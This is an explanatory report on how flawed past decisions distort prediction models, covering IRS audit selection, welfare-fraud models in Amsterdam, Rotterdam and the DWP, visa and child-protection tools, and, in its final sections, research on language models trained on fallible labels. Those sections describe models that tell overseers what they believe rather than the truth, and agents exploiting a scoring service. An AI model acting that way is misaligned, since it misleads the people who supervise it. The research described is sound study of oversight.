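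A model's prediction errors can widen a disparity even when the target is sensible and the labels are correct. Here they widened the gap between Black and other claimants from 1.08 percentage points with known credit errors to 1.75 with predicted ones. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships lack the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, while the mother's details are missing about equally often. A father who claims his own child may then look as if he is claiming someone else's. This would fit the especially large gap among unmarried men with dependents, where the audit rate was over 4 percentage points higher for Black men.

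### Whether someone owes tax or how much

A prediction target can also be poor because it ignores the size of a taxpayer's error. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the same research audits to study taxpayers at all income levels. It compared classification models, which predict whether someone has underreported tax by more than $200, with regression models, which predict the amount.

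Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 percent chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 40 percent chance of owing an extra $20,000. A classification model ranks the first taxpayer higher. A regression model predicts $450 for the first and $8,000 for the second, so it ranks the second taxpayer higher.

In the random audits, people with the highest incomes underreported most often and by the largest average amount. The IRS nevertheless audited many people on low incomes, and more accurate classification models made the mismatch worse by moving audits from high earners to people on lower-to-middle incomes. Switching to regression moved audits substantially towards high earners and raised more revenue. Standard methods for making classification models fairer reduced some of the differences between income groups but also sharply reduced revenue.

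Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the racial gap among EITC claimants came from predicting the amount of overclaimed credit rather than whether someone had overclaimed. The kinds of error the model counted mattered more.

Audit costs can undo the benefit of regression. When Black and colleagues selected returns for the most revenue per dollar of auditors' time, nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes, because audits by mail are cheap. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. Both results can be right, because picking the cheapest successful audits is different from measuring the return on a whole group's audits. But they mean that "best value" is a neutral target only after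 someone has decided which costs and revenues to count.

### When taxpayers do not answer

Random selection removes the bias in whom the IRS examines, but an auditor still decides what each taxpayer should have reported. Research auditors miss some income, particularly among the richest taxpayers. They may also reject true claims that people can't document. If Black claimants have more trouble proving where a child lived, the gap between the 27 and 16 percent error rates overstates the real difference. The study also uses the amounts auditors recommended, before any appeal.

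Operational audits have a more obvious labelling problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that between 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of audits selected through the Dependent Database ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. In these cases, if the IRS hasn't yet paid the refund, it keeps the money and records the audit as a "change", as it does when an auditor finds a mistake. Some of these taxpayers may have moved, struggled to read the letter or lacked the documents it requested.

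From 2009 until 2024, the IRS ranked suspicious returns with a model that used patterns in past audits to predict "change" or "no change". Such a model can learn to identify people who don't answer letters. For example, suppose 60 percent of the people audited in each of two groups made a mistake. Suppose also that 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second don't respond, whether or not their returns are correct, and that their audits are recorded as "change". If auditors judge everyone else correctly, the recorded rates of "change" will be 68 and 76 percent. In the earlier formula, *s* is 100 percent for both groups, but *f* is 20 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second.

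IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. They also said that nonresponse overstates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers, and that earlier research didn't suggest many nonrespondents were entitled to the credit. The effect on the racial gap may therefore be small. The simulated credit model came close to reproducing the gap without the operational labels, after training only on research audits. However, the research audits may have similar problems of proof.

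In 2024, the IRS introduced a new machine learning model to rank these returns. In a pilot, a smaller share of the audits selected using the model ended in "no change", but many ended without an adequate response from the taxpayer. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from better predicting who won't reply.

### What the IRS has changed

In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that different rates of mail audits among EITC claimants were driving the racial gap. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the agency might instead select audits based on "broader tax issues". That September, Werfel (2023) announced a substantial cut in mail audits focused on certain refundable credits. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of choosing EITC cases. According to a letter published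 by the Treasury Department (2024), the IRS now adjusts its selection of EITC cases during the year to find the most productive ones, instead of taking a fixed number.

Doing fewer credit audits reduces the effect of the target, and better information about children should improve predictions, but neither change corrects a label based on an unanswered letter. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate its "no change" rate without the cases in which letters went unanswered. The IRS agreed to this and five other recommendations, and said in January 2025 that it would present the new figures that June. GAO's status notes, which record the IRS's replies from that January, list all six as open.

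The IRS has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In fiscal year 2025, it started about 264,000 audits of people with incomes of $400,000 or less, down from 329,000 the year before, and about 43,000 audits of people with higher incomes, down from 58,000, according to Treasury inspector general figures reported by Taxgirl (2026). Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that people on middle incomes remain the least likely to be audited. These figures don't break audits down by race, so they can't show whether the gap among EITC claimants has narrowed.

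## Deployed systems in welfare, visas and child protection

Few public bodies check their own decisions as thoroughly as the IRS does in its research audits. For most other systems, outsiders have to use freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits, auditors' reports and agency publications to work out where the labels came from. The table lists five systems whose scores depended, or allegedly depended, on earlier official decisions.

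| System | What it learned from or relied on | Who made those decisions | Check against newer or separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Whether past cases were "investigation-worthy" | City staff | New investigations of the applications it flagged |
| Rotterdam's risk model | "Yes fraud" or "no fraud" | City investigators | Comparison with random selection, judged by the city |
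| DWP's advances model | Outcomes of past requests for advances | DWP staff | Staff decisions on a random sample |
| UK visa streaming tool | Nationality and, according to critics, past refusals | Visa officers | None made public |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Removal of a child from home | Caseworkers and judges | Hospital injury records |

Rule-based systems fail for a different reason than models trained on past verdicts. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly claimed debts because its designers wrote rules that assumed people earned their annual income evenly through the year.

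### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can refer it to the city's investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them.

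Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether city staff had considered it "investigation-worthy". That label is vaguer than a finding that someone wasn't entitled to benefits, because an honest applicant with confusing bank statements may still deserve a closer look. The city cooperated with Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the model and admitted to the organisation that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

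Cases entered the training data because an official had already decided to investigate them. More than 50 percent of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of the city's welfare population.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most models. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

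### Checking the flags before the pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a better test than comparing predictions with old labels, because it produced new judgments. But the investigators worked for the same city and were still judging whether a case deserved investigation. Because they re-examined only flagged applications, the test could reveal false alarms but not the cases the model missed.

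The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city chose to measure bias by the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show that the measured bias depends heavily on that choice.

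| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the last row and harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the others. This can happen because officials had judged different shares of the two groups to be worth investigating, which the figures imply were about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others. The figures can't show whether non-Dutch applicants really warranted investigation more often, because they count a flag as wrong only when an official disagreed with it. If officials were too quick to judge non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes.

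The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. They erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Bias reversal, as described by Rambachan and Roth, would produce this pattern. If caseworkers needed less suspicion to send a Dutch applicant to the investigators, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would then have rated Dutch applicants as lower risk.

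Nobody has tested the bias-reversal explanation on Amsterdam's data, and ordinary label bias could also have produced the original model's errors. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, warned of that risk in models built on historical data. Correcting label bias requires better judgments of the investigated cases, while correcting bias reversal requires data on people whom caseworkers had not singled out.

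### Changing the weights

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Developers gave more weight to past cases of Western applicants who were worth investigating and of non-Western applicants who weren't, and less to all other cases.

In an invented example, officials labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both totals become 50. Counting the remaining 60 Western applicants as about 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 each brings those totals to 50 as well. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, but no individual label changes. The method removes the difference between the groups whether it came from unfair judgments or from real differences in the applications.

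In the tests before the pilot, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted, and the model seemed to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The developers did not try to correct the bias against men.

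The city consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, and both approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, wanted it stopped. In March 2022 its members wrote that the system was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

### The live pilot and its results

The city then used the model on live applications for several months in 2023. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool, gives the period as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives it as June to August. An enforcement employee first checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating. If so, a second employee investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Unflagged applications went to ordinary benefits staff, who could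 still refer them to enforcement.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be justified than theirs. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, although the city's own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool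 as "out of use" but still states that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff.

### Separating the threshold, the data and the labels

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. The model learned from files in which more than half the cases were positive, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. If exactly half the training cases were positive, and a share *r* of live applications are, then:

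*real odds = odds implied by the score × r/(1 − r)*

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If 7 percent of live applications are worth investigating, the real odds are about 0.1, a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only applications with a real probability above 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This assumes that live cases resemble the training cases apart from the share of positives, and the 7 percent is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the calculation shows the size of the problem rather than the correct threshold. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

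Flagging more people at about the same success rate means finding more applications that deserve investigation. If the applicants in the pilot resembled earlier ones, a higher threshold, which would have flagged only the highest-scoring applications, might have made the model more accurate than the caseworkers. But changing the threshold doesn't change how a model ranks people. The model had learned to separate justified from unjustified suspicion among people already under investigation, and the patterns it learned may not hold among applicants in general.

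The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Label bias could explain the original model's errors, but not why the reweighted model did well in the earlier tests and badly in the pilot, since its training labels were the same in both. Reweighting doesn't fully explain the change either, because the reweighted model was still biased against men in the earlier tests but was biased against women in the pilot. Something other than the training data must have changed, such as who applied or how staff checked the flags.

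Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a relative difference of 22 percent. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six. Smart Check is therefore good evidence that a fairness correction can fail on new cases, but weak evidence about how much of the failure came from past verdicts.

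### Rotterdam's risk model

Rotterdam took fewer precautions. Its model learned from the "yes fraud" and "no fraud" labels described earlier, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that these came from a mix of random and targeted investigations.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a breach, investigators would find one in about 32 percent of the cases the model selected, compared with 21 percent of randomly selected cases. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's accuracy measures for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". City investigators decided what counted as fraud, so a better score would have shown closer agreement with their decisions.

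The journalists tested the model by changing people's details in copies of the training data and comparing the scores. When they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women. In the same kind of test, it was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch, and more than five times as likely to flag migrant mothers as single Dutch men.

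These tests show that the model scored otherwise identical people differently, which a simple comparison of men's and women's scores could not have shown. But some of the altered profiles may have had combinations of features that rarely occur in real life. The tests also can't show whether the higher scores were wrong. The city would not release the labels, and the journalists didn't know which people in the data it had chosen at random, so they could not compare the scores with what investigators found, let alone with what people had done.

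One of the model's features recorded each recipient's language as one of 265 codes. Many people had the code 0, and city officials admitted they didn't know what it meant. The model flagged these people more often than others.

The developers' code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the script. The city eventually found bias through other internal tests, and changed the model's features four times before suspending the model in 2021. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and said that the Dutch-language features had been an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

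### Advances on Universal Credit

DWP has used its advances model since May 2022 and has said that it learns from the outcomes of past requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which summarises an auditors' report, describes the training data as historical claimant data and fraud referrals. The difference matters because a referral records a suspicion rather than a decision. DWP withholds its description of the training data under a freedom-of-information exemption, so its public record doesn't show which account is accurate.

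The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to refer requests for Universal Credit advances to staff. In a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, the department counted a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused to pay the advance. A refusal doesn't end the person's Universal Credit claim, and they can ask for another advance, so the label doesn't show whether they were entitled to the benefit. Staff may also refuse an honest person whose circumstances they can't verify.

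For each group, the department compared how often the model referred people with how often staff then refused them. In the table, 1.00 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group and comparison | Chance of referral | Chance of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
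| People who reported an illness, compared with those who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff found far fewer of the referrals in the older group justified. The department said it would retrain the model, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model.

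The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes both older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred. The evidence for non-UK nationals is less clear, because once the model had referred them, staff refused them about as often as UK nationals. The higher referral rate could reflect a real difference in fraudulent requests. Or staff could be refusing foreign nationals more readily on the same evidence, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check. A model trained on those refusals would then learn to refer more foreign nationals, and the staff's decisions would appear to confirm its referrals.

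The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into this question in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown, partly through classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out one cause of the difference, but a model that doesn't record nationality can still treat nationalities differently if its other features are related to nationality, as Rotterdam's language features were to migrant background.

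DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective as random selection by comparing staff decisions on high-risk requests with their decisions on a random sample of high-risk and low-risk requests combined. The sample must roughly reflect the proportions of the two groups among all requests, because a half-and-half mixture could never give a ratio above 2.

The random sample does not get the kind of full investigation that the IRS carries out. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to MPs, Schofield, the department's most senior official, says that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP instead uses its wider statistics to estimate that such fraud cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had rated high-risk, which directly saved less than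 £5 million. DWP gave a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July, in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

### Models for reviewing existing claims

Each year DWP investigates a random sample of existing Universal Credit claims to estimate fraud and error. It also runs Targeted Case Reviews, which check claims considered at risk of being wrong. In 2024–25 the targeted reviews found errors in 20 percent of claims, compared with 24 percent in the random sample.

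Choosing claims that seemed risky therefore appears to have worked no better than choosing at random. The department told the auditors that the figures aren't fully comparable, since the random investigations record errors as small as 10p while the targeted reviews look for larger ones. The objection is reasonable. Whether a claim is labelled as an error depends on the definition used, so a model trained on both kinds of check would learn partly from the difference between their definitions.

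By October 2025 the department was developing four more models, three for major areas of fraud in Universal Credit and one to help staff detect and correct errors in existing claims. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, based on internal documents the campaign group obtained, reports disparities in pilot tools as well as in the advances model. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

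If such a model learns from earlier reviews, it will also learn the department's definitions. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP classifies an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and is suspected of fraudulent intent. No court has to find that the claimant meant to deceive. Overpayments classified this way cost an estimated £6.8 billion in 2025–26, according to the annual statistics.

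DWP sometimes records a claimant error when people wrongly declare income from other benefits, even though its own files show what they receive. The auditors regard this as the department's mistake. DWP estimates that failing to take account of other benefits led to £62 million in overpayments in 2025–26, across the benefits it measured. A model could predict the "claimant error" label perfectly in these cases and still direct reviewers towards people whose records the department could have corrected itself.

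MPs have struggled to get figures on results. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion of the referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the published accounts of the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a payment decision, but the reply leaves out those referrals.

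### The UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red streams, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law.

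They argued that the tool relied partly on its own past results. If officials had refused many applicants of one nationality, those refusals helped justify treating that nationality as high-risk. New applicants then faced more scrutiny and more refusals, which supported the same rating in later years. This is the kind of feedback loop described earlier, but it doesn't require machine learning, since officials can create one by updating a list of risky nationalities from refusal statistics.

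Closer scrutiny may find forged documents that a quick check would miss, so a higher refusal rate would not prove that the extra refusals were wrong. Refused applicants also stay abroad, so nobody learns whether they would have obeyed the visa conditions. The Home Office could have tested whether the extra refusals were justified if it had assigned some applications to streams at random, or had officials reassess some without seeing the colour, but neither side published such a test.

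The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. It promised to redesign the process and consider the concerns about nationality and unconscious bias, but did not accept the allegations. The court therefore never ruled on whether past refusals distorted later ones. The argument describes a plausible way this could happen, but the public evidence doesn't show how many people it affected.

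### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. The version introduced in 2018 predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues' outcome model predicts the same thing and has the same gap in its data on families nobody investigated.

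In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool measures what the community and the agency do about families, rather than whether a child is harmed. Many of the records come from public services that poorer families use more often, so the tool has less data on a family that pays for private treatment. If poverty also makes the authorities more likely to remove a child, the features and the label will be distorted in the same way.

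The developers, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan and the social work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein, defended using removal as the outcome to predict because it is serious and hotline workers don't control it. Caseworkers have to seek it and a judge has to approve it. The county also doesn't show the score to the caseworkers who investigate, so a high score can't directly persuade them to recommend removal. These are good answers to the worry that the model only copies hotline workers, but caseworkers and judges may still share assumptions about poor families.

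In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that if the county had followed the tool automatically, the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have differed by about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions. County officials replied that the comparison was hypothetical, because workers always make the decision. That defends the way the county uses the tool, but it also means that the workers kept the gap smaller than the model would have.

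The developers' best evidence comes from outside the child protection system. In a study published in 2020, they and their colleagues calculated scores for past reports and linked them to hospital records. Children with the highest scores had been treated in hospital for injuries, including injuries that doctors attributed to abuse, much more often than children with low scores. Hotline workers and family judges don't decide whether a child arrives at hospital with a broken arm, so the scores must reflect danger as well as the agency's habits.

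Hospital records are an incomplete measure of harm. They include accidental injuries, and they can miss neglect, which is the most common reason for removal in the United States but may cause no injury. Doctors must also report suspected abuse, so a hospital visit can lead to the hotline call that produces a score. The study supports using the scores to decide which families need attention, but it doesn't show that the removals used as labels were right, because an injured child might have been safe at home with more support.

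### What case reports can establish

Case reports can establish how an agency built and tested a system, and a single well-documented one is enough to show that a failure is possible. Amsterdam's experience shows that equal error rates in a careful test do not guarantee equal error rates in use, whatever caused the difference there.

The documented cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are. For Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The systems open to study may be better than the secret ones because their owners had less to hide, or worse because a scandal or lawsuit drew attention to them.

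Even a cooperative agency controls much of the evidence. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. They couldn't recreate the original division between training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's own report. The journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the figures but could not check them case by case.

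Case reports give their weakest evidence on the effect of the labels, because the training data, the threshold, the staff and the applicants often change together. To isolate that effect, an agency could train two copies of the same model on the same cases, one with the original decisions as labels and the other with new, independent findings. It could then test both on people it had chosen at random and investigated in full. None of the five agencies has published such a comparison.

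## Experiments with language models trained on flawed judgments

None of those agencies trained the same model on two sets of labels, but researchers can do this with tasks whose answers they already know. Many of these experiments use large language models. Unlike the scoring tools in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, these models first learn from vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. By the time developers fine-tune such a model, training it further on a particular task, it may already contain enough information to work out the right answer. Fine-tuning on an official's decisions might lead the model to use that information, or it might teach the model to predict the official's decisions, including the mistakes.

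### Reporting the facts or predicting the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A robber could tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, and a model that correctly predicts the camera's picture must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. To find out whether the diamond is really there, developers add a component called a reporter and train it on answers from people who watched the video.

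Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers using the model's own information about the vault, or a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

The same thing could happen in court. In a hypothetical example, developers give a language model the complete files of three theft cases and train it on the judge's findings.

| Evidence in the file | Did the defendant do it? | Judge's finding | Direct translator | Human simulator |
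|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage of the theft | Yes | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| An alibi that the defence proves | No | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A mistaken eyewitness, and phone records placing the defendant elsewhere that nobody checked | No | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

Both reporters match the judge in the first two cases, so training favours neither. In the third, only the human simulator matches the judge, so training favours it. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data has the same effect. Deleting the third case wouldn't solve the problem, because both reporters would then fit the data perfectly and the developers still couldn't tell which one they had.

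One proposed way to rule out the human simulator is to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a human would find plausible. This would make its answers vary more but wouldn't make them any truer.

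These arguments don't establish how often the problems they describe occur. Some evidence suggests that a model can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models, which researchers trained to make certain errors. A simple statistical probe could recover correct answers from the models' internal activity even when their output was wrong.

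### Strong models trained by weaker ones

In the best-known experiments on this question, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a fallible human. Working at OpenAI, they followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
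3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best accuracy it could reach. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

*gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

In a version with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42 percent of the gap, while a student that only copied its supervisor would have recovered none of it.

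On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10 percent. That task is arguably closer to adjudication, since it involves judging quality rather than giving a fixed answer.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the student agrees with it on 80 percent of cases, at least 10 percent must be shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. It also helped to add a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels.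 With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

An agency with a huge archive of decisions has less reason to expect a model to become more accurate than the decisions it learns from. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, when the student model was much larger than the supervisor model that labeled its training data, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. They expect that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly, including its errors. Developers could stop training when accuracy begins to fall, but they would need correct answers to detect the fall.

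Human errors may also be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's errors, because pretraining text contains so much human reasoning. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their comparison. This weakness seems especially relevant to courts, whose published opinions explain at length how judges reached their conclusions, including wrong ones.

### Later attempts to recover the truth

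Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and had recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents, working in parallel, recovered 97 percent within five days.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent, estimated how the supervisor's error rates varied with the features of each example, then combined those estimates with the larger model's own predictions. In effect, it estimated *s(x)* and *f(x)* from the earlier formula using what the larger model had learned in pretraining instead of correct labels. If the larger model's predictions had shared the supervisor's bias, the method could have treated shared errors as correct.

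The 97 percent also depended on scores calculated from the correct labels. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. A benefit office has no such scoring service. When the researchers applied the error-rate method to a larger Claude model, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In the mathematics test, the agents also found a shortcut, since the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct.

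*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no outside labels. A model labels the examples itself, and the method searches for a set of labels in which each is easy to predict from the others. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels in a third task. This suggests that human labels sometimes add little to what a model has already learned. But labels can be consistent because they reflect a consistent prejudice, so the method would be riskier for a question on which most of the pretraining text is wrong.

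In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that strong models often did worse than their weak supervisors when the test examples differed from the training examples. Amsterdam introduced this kind of difference when it trained a model on people already under investigation and then used it to score ordinary applicants.

### Why systematic errors are harder to overcome

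Suppose officials wrongly reject 1,000 of 10,000 valid claims. If they make these mistakes at random, nothing in the files predicts them, and a model can reproduce them only by memorising 1,000 separate exceptions. If instead the officials reject every claimant with foreign bank statements, one short rule reproduces all 1,000 mistakes. Training favours that rule because it brings the model closer to the officials' decisions in 1,000 cases at once.

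Burns and colleagues used science questions to test how a student model learns from a supervisor's flawed labels. They first gave the supervisor only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student then did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the supervisor's own, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the addition, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

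In another test, they added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's opinion. Students then recovered only 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent without the sentence. The confidence term barely helped. Case files often contain a similar hint, such as a probation officer's recommendation that the judge usually follows. A model could match most verdicts by learning to repeat the recommendation.

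Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch, which removed the influence of pretraining. Each mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. The largest model in the main experiment assigned correct solutions 59 percent of the probability when the errors were random, but about 49 percent when the wrong solutions all followed one false rule.

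The advantage with random errors was modest, and the smaller models in that experiment didn't show it. Consistency doesn't fully explain the results, because a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, still left the correct answer with about 56 percent. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

More unlabelled cases can't show which errors a model will drop. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simplified class of models. In one example, the supervisor's answers contain a component that the student can't represent. Losing that component raises the average squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 if the component is correct, but lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25 if it is mistaken. The cases, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both situations.

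The component could be a judge's reaction to a defendant's manner in court. As in the bail studies, that reaction may or may not be informative. Li and Cai show that some correct labels can be enough to determine whether such a component is informative, and that the number needed may be small.

### Models that side with their grader

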